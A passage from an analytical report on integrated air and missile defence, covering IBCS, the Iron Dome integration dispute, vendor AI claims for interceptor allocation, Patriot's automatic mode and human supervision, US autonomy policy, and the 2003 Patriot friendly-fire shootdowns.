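Poland has gone furthest in adopting IBCS. In December 2025 it declared its IBCS-controlled Patriots fully operational (U.S. Army, *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system*, 2025). American units are at an earlier stage. Soldiers from the US commands in Europe and South Korea visited an Army software centre in 2025 to learn about the system (U.S. Army, *Center supports battle command system from lab to field*, 2025). In October 2025, Northrop Grumman announced that the first production equipment was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific (EDR Magazine, *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test*, 2025).

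Production is slow, with just under two battalion sets a year currently planned, according to Laird. At that rate, equipping the US Army's roughly 15 Patriot battalions would take about eight years. Northrop Grumman says it could make enough for up to 24 battalions a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Northrop Grumman supplier network accelerates production and deployment*. If so, money and Army plans limit the pace more than factory capacity does. Laird estimates that about $720 million a year would pay for a fourfold increase in production.

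The equipment is also bulky. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) reports that the Army asked companies for a smaller design in October 2025 because the existing hardware limits how easily units can move and set up. Laird supports IBCS but criticises its large tents, towers and clusters of vehicles, which satellites can easily spot. He warns that losing one big command post could blind the local defence. Williams emphasises that the network reroutes data automatically when it loses a part. Both can be right, because rerouting helps when a relay fails but cannot replace the only command post in an area. A second command post on the same network could take over if the Army has placed one there.

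The Army is also developing an IBCS-controlled launcher for shorter-range interceptors, called IFPC. In a trial from July to November 2024, communications between the launcher and its command post failed frequently during simulated missions, according to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*. The simulation also failed to produce an interceptor's flight for most of the launches that soldiers ordered. The Army cancelled a live test against several targets at once, so DOT&E had two live flights from which to judge the system's effectiveness. The Army nevertheless sent prototypes to South Korea in the 2025 budget year.

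### Why Iron Dome did not join IBCS

American officials distinguish between interoperable and integrated systems. Interoperable systems can exchange information, such as tracks, but each controls its own launchers. In an integrated network, one command post can use both systems' launchers. Automatic allocation between Patriot and Iron Dome would need integration, or at least a very fast exchange of orders between their battle managers.

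The US Army bought two Iron Dome batteries in 2019 and soon concluded that it could not integrate them. In March 2020 General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, told Congress that the obstacles included interoperability and cybersecurity. Murray told Breaking Defense (2020) that the Army did not yet know whether technical data from Rafael, the Israeli maker, would solve the problem, but he expected it to be "exceptionally difficult" to connect Iron Dome to other systems, especially the Sentinel radar.

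That month the Army dropped a plan to buy two more batteries. Dahlgren reports in *US Army Suspends Iron Dome Adoption* that officials cited Iron Dome's lack of testing against advanced cruise missiles and Israel's reluctance to share the source code, the human-readable instructions from which programmers build software. With the code, American engineers could have looked for security weaknesses before connecting Israeli software to an Army network.

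Integration seemed possible again in May 2023, when Moshe Patel, head of the Israel Missile Defense Organization, said the two countries had resolved their disagreements and Israel would provide whatever the Army needed to connect the batteries fully to IBCS. But Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, replied that the Army had no requirement for the Iron Dome software, though it was reviewing the matter. Both statements appear in C4ISRNET's *Israel intends to share data* (2023). The Army planned instead to link the batteries to an older command system by the end of that year.

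In November 2023, before that deadline, the Army leased both batteries to Israel. Roaten reports in *US leasing Iron Dome to Israel for 11 months* that Bush said this was the fastest way to get more batteries to the Middle East. The C4ISRNET article also describes a way around the source code dispute, proposed in 2020 by Henry Obering, a former director of the US Missile Defense Agency. A third party would hold the code in escrow, and trusted officials would have access to it there, so that Israel could protect its trade secrets.

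The US Marine Corps found a simpler solution by taking the Tamir interceptor and a launcher without the Israeli radar and battle manager. The Marines used an American radar and command centre in their first live-fire test of the complete system, announced in October 2024 (Shoval, 2024, *Israel's Iron Dome performs overseas as Marines adopt system*). Breaking Defense (2026) reported a delivery to the Marines in May 2026. The Marines' success suggests that the interceptor and launcher can work with American equipment, and that the Army's main difficulty was joining two complete command systems.

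The Army may now follow a similar route. It is considering Iron Dome's interceptor, Tamir, for the IFPC launcher, according to BoltFlight's *U.S. Army Advances Cruise Missile Defense with Israeli-Derived Tamir Interceptor*, but the company that makes the American version still has to show that it works with IBCS. If it does, IBCS could choose between a Patriot interceptor and a Tamir for the same cruise missile, without using Iron Dome's battle manager.

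### How Israel coordinates its layers

Each Israeli layer has its own battle manager. The software company mPrest developed Iron Dome's, and the Israeli company Elbit Systems made those for David's Sling (Golden Almond) and Arrow (Citron Tree).

Citron Tree takes in data from Arrow's radar and outside sources, assesses threats and plans interceptions. A separate launch control centre, Hazelnut Tree, manages the launchers and has safeguards against accidental launches. Citron Tree has a manual and a fully automatic mode, according to Manara Magazine's *Iran-Israel Conflict Raises Questions on Effectiveness of AI-Integrated Air Defence Systems*. In automatic mode, it can run Arrow engagements without step-by-step approval, even against several missiles at once. The existence of this mode doesn't show that crews normally use it, or that the software can also fire David's Sling.

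The Israeli Air Force commands all the layers and coordinates them at a level above the individual batteries. Its commanders make some of the choices between layers, such as using David's Sling to save Arrow 3 interceptors. A commander can set a rule like this before an attack, and the software can then apply it to each missile. In December 2020 Israel's defence ministry announced tests in which Arrow, David's Sling and Iron Dome worked together against simulated threats. Such cooperation requires the systems to share tracks, but people or fixed rules could still choose the layer.

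Israel also has links with American units. Citron Tree was designed to exchange data with Patriot over Link 16, a radio data network that NATO forces use, and in joint tests it passed targets to Patriot batteries. The American radar in Israel and the THAAD battery sent in 2024 add sensors and interceptors with American crews. To defend Israel against Iran's missiles and drones in April 2024, Israel, the United States and others had to connect national systems not designed to share fire-control data in real time. Laird calls that defence "coordinated rather than truly integrated" and blames the arrangement for high use of interceptors, but he gives no figures to separate wasted shots from those that a large attack would have required anyway.

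A network from the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries could connect the layers more closely. *When Every Second Counts*, an article by Barak Israel, a product manager at the company, describes how aircraft, ships and ground batteries on the network share data within milliseconds and algorithms assign each threat to "the most capable shooter". The article names no customer and does not claim that the network runs Israeli batteries. The milliseconds refer to data delay, not to how fast a battery responds.

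### Does one program choose among all three?

The table compares the command systems that come closest.

| Command system | Patriot | David's Sling | Iron Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCS | Controls radars and launchers | Not connected | Batteries not integrated; Tamir under consideration |
| US Marine Corps system | Not included | Not included | Tamir and launcher, with American radar and command centre |
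| Citron Tree, for Arrow | Passed targets to it in tests | Worked with it in tests | Worked with it in tests |
| Greek national network, planned for about 2029 | To be connected | To be connected | Not included |

The accounts of these systems describe no single program that chooses automatically among Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome. Israel could have had a secret one between 2017 and 2024, when its air force operated all three. Citron Tree's tests with Patriot show that part of the necessary data exchange worked. But passing a target to another system is a smaller task than weighing the stocks, kill probabilities and engagement windows of three systems against a whole attack.

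### What companies and journalists call AI

"AI" can refer to very different kinds of software. A program that predicts a missile's path from gravity and air drag follows formulas that engineers wrote. Optimisation software searches possible plans for the one with the lowest expected loss. In machine learning, a program adjusts its own settings to fit many examples, such as past attacks, and then applies the pattern to new cases. Air defence needed path prediction and optimisation long before the current wave of AI, and neither requires machine learning.

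The distinction matters because each kind of program fails for a different reason. A path calculation fails if the missile manoeuvres, and an optimiser fails if its kill probabilities are wrong. A learned program fails if the attack differs from its training examples, often with no sign that its output is unreliable.

Manara Magazine's article credits Citron Tree with using "AI tools" to manage interceptions, but it cites a 2014 description of Arrow 2, which entered service in 2000. Automatic threat assessment from around 2000 most likely relies on ordinary calculation and rules. Later upgrades may have added machine learning, but the 2014 description is not enough to establish that.

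### A learned system for public warnings

The clearest case of machine learning in use is the Israeli system that recommends public alerts. According to Ynetnews, the system has data on about 60,000 missiles and drones launched at Israel since 7 October 2023, including each one's launch place and time, altitude, speed, and what is known about its point of impact. It also takes in the weather, road traffic, available shelters, and the positions of schools and air defence batteries. Kochav, the former air defence commander, says it keeps improving, partly through people but mainly through AI.

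Forecasting where a missile will land suits machine learning because the system can compare its early forecasts with where missiles fell in past attacks and adjust. Its output goes to the Home Front Command, and nothing in the account connects it to a battle manager or a launcher. Better forecasts could in principle help Iron Dome ignore harmless rockets, but a wrong forecast would then do more harm than an unnecessary siren.

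The 60,000 examples probably cover some threats much better than others. The roughly 370 ballistic missiles that Iran launched in the first four days of the June 2025 war are only 0.6 percent of that total. Iran has launched more since, but short-range rockets and drones must still make up most of the records. The shortage of ballistic missile examples is partly offset by the fact that all ballistic missiles obey the same laws of motion.

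### AI products for allocating interceptors

The Israeli company Omnisys sells software that comes closer to weapon-target assignment. BRO-AD (Battle Resource Optimization for Air Defence) uses data on interceptor stocks and performance, the weather and threat behaviour to recommend which targets and defended places to prioritise, which interceptor to use and in what order to fire. Egozi, in *AI-Driven BRO-AD is considered to boost the efficiency*, adds that it can handle weapons from several makers and work either inside an existing command system or beside it.

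The software's name and description both suggest optimisation. Omnisys calls the recommendations AI-driven, but Egozi's article doesn't indicate which parts of the software, if any, were trained on data. He writes that Germany plans to integrate the software, but cites no contract, date or test result. Germany has both Patriot and Arrow 3, so such software could in principle recommend which to use. Omnisys bases its case on endurance, citing NATO exercises with up to 1,500 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target a minute. At that rate, the number of interceptors in stock matters more than the speed of the calculation, unless the targets arrive in waves.

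The US Army chose Anduril's Lattice software in November 2025 for IBCS-M, a version of IBCS for defending troops against small drones. Lattice combines sensor data and automates much of the fire control, so one operator can deal with several drones at once. DefenseScoop's account of the choice relies largely on Anduril's announcement. Anduril says that in a seven-day trial in Arizona, Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and destroyed all four targets.

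Four hits in four attempts are promising but leave the true success rate very uncertain. A system that hits only 47 percent of the time would do this about one time in twenty. Anduril describes what Lattice did with phrases such as "autonomy-enhanced fire control" and "kill-chain optimization", which don't make clear whether a learned program chose the weapon. The trial also involved small drones, so it provides little evidence about allocating Patriot interceptors to ballistic missiles.

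Northrop Grumman has a separate plan for IBCS itself. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with Camgian, an American AI company whose Reactor software would rank possible responses to an attack. According to Camgian (2026), Reactor would assess a drone swarm, a cruise missile and a ballistic missile together instead of as separate tracks. It would check the options against the stock of interceptors, the time available and the rules on who may authorise what. The operator would see a ranked list with the evidence, assumptions and rejected alternatives, and then decide.

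Camgian claims that this would produce a decision "in seconds instead of minutes". Unlike many statements about AI and speed, the claim is about air defence, but it comes from an invented scenario rather than a measured trial. The company says the partners "intend to apply" Reactor to IBCS. Poland declared its IBCS-controlled Patriots fully operational seven months before the partnership, so the existing system can evidently select weapons without Reactor.

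Camgian wants to keep Reactor separate from the command system so that it can update the AI without waiting for IBCS to be certified. Camgian could then adapt the software sooner to a new enemy tactic. But the recommendations could also change after the Army had finished testing IBCS, which displays them, and a crew with half a minute to decide may depend heavily on the top recommendation. The Army would therefore need to test each important update with IBCS, which would use up some of the time saved.

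In September 2026, the Pentagon was still looking for better tools to sort missile threats. Existing tools are poor at telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their threat models up to date, according to a Defense Innovation Unit call for proposals quoted in Military Times. Machine learning may help more with those problems than with assigning interceptors, because the patterns that distinguish a warhead from decoys and debris are hard to write down as formulas. An assignment program can only work with the objects that the tracking software has separated.

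## What is left for the human operator to decide?

A Patriot operator's job depends on which mode the battery is in. In semi-automatic mode, the battery needs the operator's approval to fire, so hesitating too long lets the target through. In automatic mode, it fires without approval, and an operator who wants to prevent a launch has to intervene in time.

### Patriot's two modes

The table is based on how *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an engagement. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

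| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify the object | The radar and computer do this, and people add outside information | The same |
| Judge whether it is hostile and a valid target | People assess the situation and apply the rules of engagement | The same, but the battery does not wait for them to finish |
| Decide whether to fire | The battery fires only if the operator approves | The battery fires unless the operator stops it |
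| Interceptor in flight | The operator can abort it | The same |

In automatic mode the battery launches on its own, so the operator has to finish every check before it does. Hawley's main criticism is that this mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's decisions and still leave the rest of the engagement to it.

The accounts of Iron Dome's first interception in 2011 and its false alarm in 2018 both describe people deciding whether to fire. This resembles semi-automatic mode, though the system could still have an automatic setting for larger attacks.

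David's Sling is harder to judge. The company that makes its battle manager also makes Arrow's, which has a fully automatic mode. David's Sling may well have one too, but a shared manufacturer is weak evidence of that.

### A mode built for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American ballistic missile defence to enter service. Safeguard briefly protected nuclear missile silos in North Dakota in the mid-1970s. Once people authorised it to begin, its computer ran most of the battle.

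That was reasonable for Safeguard. It was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there is no ordinary air traffic, and letting one through would have been far worse than wasting an interceptor. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that an object is hostile, B the loss that firing would prevent if it is, and F the loss from firing if it is not. Firing is worthwhile if

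h × B > (1 − h) × F

or if h is greater than F/(B + F). Suppose a wasted interceptor counts as a loss of 1 and a nuclear warhead that gets through as a loss of 1,000. The computer should then fire at anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a warhead.

For Patriot, the loss from firing by mistake (F) may be a friendly aircraft and its crew. The threshold for firing rises to 50 percent if that loss equals the damage that firing would prevent, and to 80 percent if it is four times as great.

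Patriot also encounters many more doubtful cases because it works in lower airspace, where airliners, friendly jets, drones and cruise missiles may all be flying at once. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might have been useful in some Cold War situations. Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted it to be the normal way of using Patriot.

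In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Semi-automatic mode gave them too little computer support for such fast and complex engagements, so they switched to automatic. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

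### Decisions before the attack

In automatic mode, people make most of their decisions before the first missile appears. They decide:

- which places to defend, and how much each is worth
- which types of object the battery may engage without approval (in Iraq in 2003, for instance, some Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles)
- where friendly aircraft may fly safely, and which airspace is prohibited
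- how much evidence the software needs before it treats an object as hostile
- how many interceptors to fire at each target, and how many to keep
- who may change the mode, and when
- who holds engagement authority.

Engagement authority determines whether a crew can use the time it has. US Army Patriot units work under the control of the Air Force, which flies its own aircraft in the same airspace. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot crew could fire in self-defence without asking permission. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew that right and allowed only shots it specifically authorised. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get authorisation, so the change effectively removed Patriot from combat, Hawley writes. The Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots in 2017.

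Suppose a request for approval takes 60 seconds. A crew with 167 seconds to decide, as in the earlier example of a missile detected soon after launch, can wait for the answer, but a crew with 32 seconds cannot. A commander could solve this by giving batteries advance permission to engage ballistic missiles while keeping the decision on aircraft at a higher post. The weak point would be classification, because if the software mislabeled a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the battery would already have permission to engage it.

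People can spend hours or months thinking through rules written in advance, and commanders can test them in exercises. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, present Israel's public alerts as a model. By their account, a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds without a human decision, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. But rules for firing need a much lower error rate than rules for sirens, because an interceptor fired by mistake can kill a pilot, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

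Advance rules also have to cover situations that nobody expected, such as the machine-gun fire that set off Iron Dome in 2018.

### What is a veto worth in a few seconds?

During an attack, the operator can still check the computer's classification, add outside information, approve or stop an engagement, and abort an interceptor in flight, but each of these takes time. Suppose a battery in automatic mode will launch in 15 seconds. If the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alert and 5 to read the track's speed, height and identification, that leaves 7 seconds to ask another post whether a friendly aircraft is in the area, and a voice call can easily take longer.

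After launch, the operator has until the interceptor reaches the target. That was 25 seconds in the earlier ballistic missile example, but the operator may be busy with the next target by then.

A veto helps when it stops a mistaken shot and does harm when it stops a correct one. Let e be the share of engagements aimed at the wrong object, r the chance that the operator catches such an error in time, and s the chance that the operator stops a correct engagement. On average, the veto is worth having if

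e × r × F > (1 − e) × s × B

with F and B as before. The next table assumes that operators wrongly stop one correct engagement in a hundred. The other figures are also invented.

| Situation | Engagements aimed at the wrong object | Errors the operator catches | The veto is worth having if F is greater than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile barrage with a clear radar picture | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 20 × B |
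| Crowded airspace, enough time to check | 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.18 × B |
| Crowded airspace, a few seconds to check | 1 in 10 | 5% | 1.8 × B |

In the barrage, the operator would do more harm than good unless losing a friendly aircraft were at least 20 times as bad as the damage a correct shot prevents. In crowded airspace with time to check, the veto is clearly valuable. When the operator has only a few seconds, the veto loses nine tenths of its benefit but still causes as many wrong refusals, or more if a hurried operator makes more mistakes. One wrong target in ten is not an extreme assumption, since by Hawley's count two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft.

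The operator also needs information that the computer does not have. If the screen shows only the computer's own classification, the operator has little reason to disagree with it. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. A person made that decision, so requiring human approval is not enough to prevent such a mistake.

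### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley objects to the assumption that a person watching an automatic system will reliably step in when it goes wrong. He does not oppose automatic fire itself, and he accepts that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot or who supervised too closely because they did not trust the machine.

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this. They struggle to concentrate for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and they learn to stop checking a system that is usually right. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing.

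Operators who rarely control an engagement also lose the skills they would need to take over. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to intervene.

More automation can therefore require better operators. They have less to do from minute to minute, but they need to understand how the computer reaches its decisions to recognise a bad one. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. For years, American rules had required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined this clearly, and he found that officials could consider the requirement met just because a person was at the console.

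Hawley calls this position between manual control and full, reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground". The machine is not reliable enough to work without people, but people are not good at supervising it. He expected this to last for the foreseeable future.

He recommends crews who know the system can be wrong, training built on difficult cases instead of "rote drills", and designs that engineers can still change after testing them with skilled operators. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as organisations that do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. In his view, Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2017.

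Much of this rests on Hawley's own experience and on research into other automated work, such as flying. He gives no figures for how often Patriot operators catch errors. He had also warned against automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral observer of the shootdowns. But his written warning came 11 years before them, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

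### What US commanders are asking for

Missile defence commanders have recently asked for more automation. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted a system that could identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) adds that such defences would have to be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. The phrase "act first, ask later" comes from the headline, not from Gainey. He put accurate identification first, and he considered adding sensors, intelligence and people more important than relying on autonomous weapons alone.

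The US Navy's Phalanx gun can already detect and shoot at incoming objects without human approval. Defense One notes that a ship in open water is less likely to hit a bystander by mistake than a weapon on land. Phalanx also fires only at very short range, where there is no time for anything else.

The Army was also planning more autonomous air defence units. Major General Lozano said they had to be ready after 2027 in case the Army was called on to support Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (Defense News, 2025) reports that the Army would begin by defining what human operators do at their terminals. This is a sensible start, because a job that looks like routine button-pressing may include checks that nobody has written down.

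General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that operators should be able to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and would want more of it as a fight speeds up. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that he also wants Patriot, THAAD and Aegis to work as one system. In September he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that can respond in milliseconds (La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*), which would be far too fast for a person to approve anything.

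An adjustable system avoids Patriot's all-or-nothing choice, but someone has to decide when to adjust it. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who determines that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would then reject, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. For example, an enemy might send cheap decoys to trigger automatic mode while friendly aircraft are returning.

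Operators would also switch, at the busiest moment of the attack, from approving shots to supervising them. Hawley's argument suggests that they would handle the switch badly unless they had practised it often.

Hawley and the commanders largely agree about a barrage of ballistic missiles. They differ more over drones and crowded airspace, where Gainey's plan depends on accurate identification, which failed in 2003. Better sensors and software may have reduced that problem since then, but a commander's stated goals don't establish the error rate. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, was more cautious. He could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but said people must first be confident that it will use violence only where they intend, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

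### What does US policy allow?

The main American rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapon designs to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can satisfy this rule by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then works by itself, without controlling it manually or approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

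Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts from this review certain weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed platforms such as ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption covers weapons that choose and engage "materiel targets", meaning objects, under an operator's supervision. The weapon may stand away from the base if a network connects them.

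Patriot in automatic mode, defending an air base against ballistic missiles, appears to fit this description closely. The wording applies less clearly to a battery that protects a whole city. Weapons without any autonomous mode do not need the review either.

Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The armed forces must test them realistically, review their legality and train their operators. The controls must show which actions the system will take and which the operator must take. A weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. Officials must record why a system qualifies for the exemption, both before development and before it enters service.

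The exemption relies on supervision, which Hawley considers the weakest part of the arrangement. The training and display requirements address some of his concerns. But the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene, so a system could have a working stop button and give its operator only two seconds to use it.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, while keeping commanders accountable. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic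 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that month to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update. He was concerned about changes that would shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to use their own judgment (Gallego, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition, which would treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a battle manager that chose and fired interceptors by itself could need its own review, even if the batteries it controlled had been in service for decades.

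US military guidance on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guidance covers targeting in general rather than air defence specifically. In air defence, Patriot has been able to start engagements under human monitoring since the 1980s.

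### Humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, also applies to defensive fire. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept many of its basic rules as binding custom.

An incoming military missile is a lawful target, and shooting it down normally protects civilians. The difficult cases involve misidentification and falling debris. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so a crew with three minutes has to check more than a crew with ten seconds. A commander who could have provided better identification data beforehand cannot excuse a mistake by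 the short decision time alone.

The law also requires feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and it forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An air defence battery could, for example, intercept a missile over fields instead of a suburb if both are possible. The defender should also avoid placing batteries in densely populated areas where feasible, because an enemy may lawfully attack the batteries. These rules protect civilians, so mistakenly shooting down a friendly military aircraft generally does not violate them. Preventing that depends on military rules and training.

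None of this requires a person to approve every interceptor. But an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is a reason to keep a way to abort interceptors in flight. In automatic mode, much of the legal responsibility moves to the people who chose the mode, the zones and the threat classes. According to RUSI's commentary on American strikes in Iran, commanders and analysts must answer for errors that harm civilians even when nobody explicitly decided to strike the target. For air defence, investigators would need a record of the settings, who approved them and what the operator did in the last few seconds.

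## Why has automatic engagement hit friendly aircraft?

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. In both cases the software misclassified a friendly jet, or perhaps a false signal near one, as an incoming missile. Radio identification, data links, training and command arrangements then failed to correct the mistake. The evidence is much weaker for other friendly-fire losses that commentators have since blamed on automation.

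### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado strike jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second was descending through about 5,500 metres when a Patriot interceptor hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The battery's American crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) radio query and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles.

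The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, states that the crew launched the interceptor. Hawley, the US Army psychologist, implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case the crew only had to let the launch go ahead. Either way, the computer had misclassified the jet before the launch.

The British board of inquiry found eight contributing factors. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. A jet starting its descent towards Ali Al Salem fitted this definition. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

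The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, also had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted signal, Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. A British missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any queries during the mission.

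The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted the missing codes as another contributing factor, though Mode 1 could have saved the Tornado only if the transponder fault had not also disabled it.

The crew also knew little about the rest of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder if they had known more about the surrounding airspace.

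Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The board estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first classification and when the battery was ready to fire. The crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in 10 seconds.

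The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which areas their missiles covered. Aircraft with a failed transponder had a separate procedure, but the crew did not know theirs had failed.

Little had broken apart from the transponder. The computer applied its criteria, the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement and the pilot flew the approved route. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013), analyses the case with a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts, even if each part works as designed. This method fits the British findings better than a search for one culprit.

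US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, gave a narrower account, attributing the misidentification to the transponder failure. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On 24 March the radar of a Patriot battery about 50 km south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

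Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot probably knew that a missile battery's radar was tracking the jet but may have thought the battery was Iraqi. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he expected investigators to look closely at Patriot's automatic mode because he suspected the radar might have locked on without an operator's involvement, though this was not an established finding. Whether or not the radar locked on automatically, a human pilot misidentified the battery and fired.

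The incident also shows that Patriot crews had some reason to fear anti-radiation missiles, although this one came from their own side.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check of each target before a launch. Hawley writes that they told the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The table shows how the two settings combined.

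| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No launch | Launch only if the operator approves |
| **Automatic mode** | No launch | Launch unless the operator stops it |

A battery could not fire while its launchers were on standby. But if it was in automatic mode and already had a target, making the launchers ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire.

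On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. An apparent ballistic missile track appeared at the Patriot battalion's control post. The tactical director, who was running the engagement there, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

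CENTCOM's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a more deliberate decision. In this account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the control post, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the control post ordered two interceptors launched.

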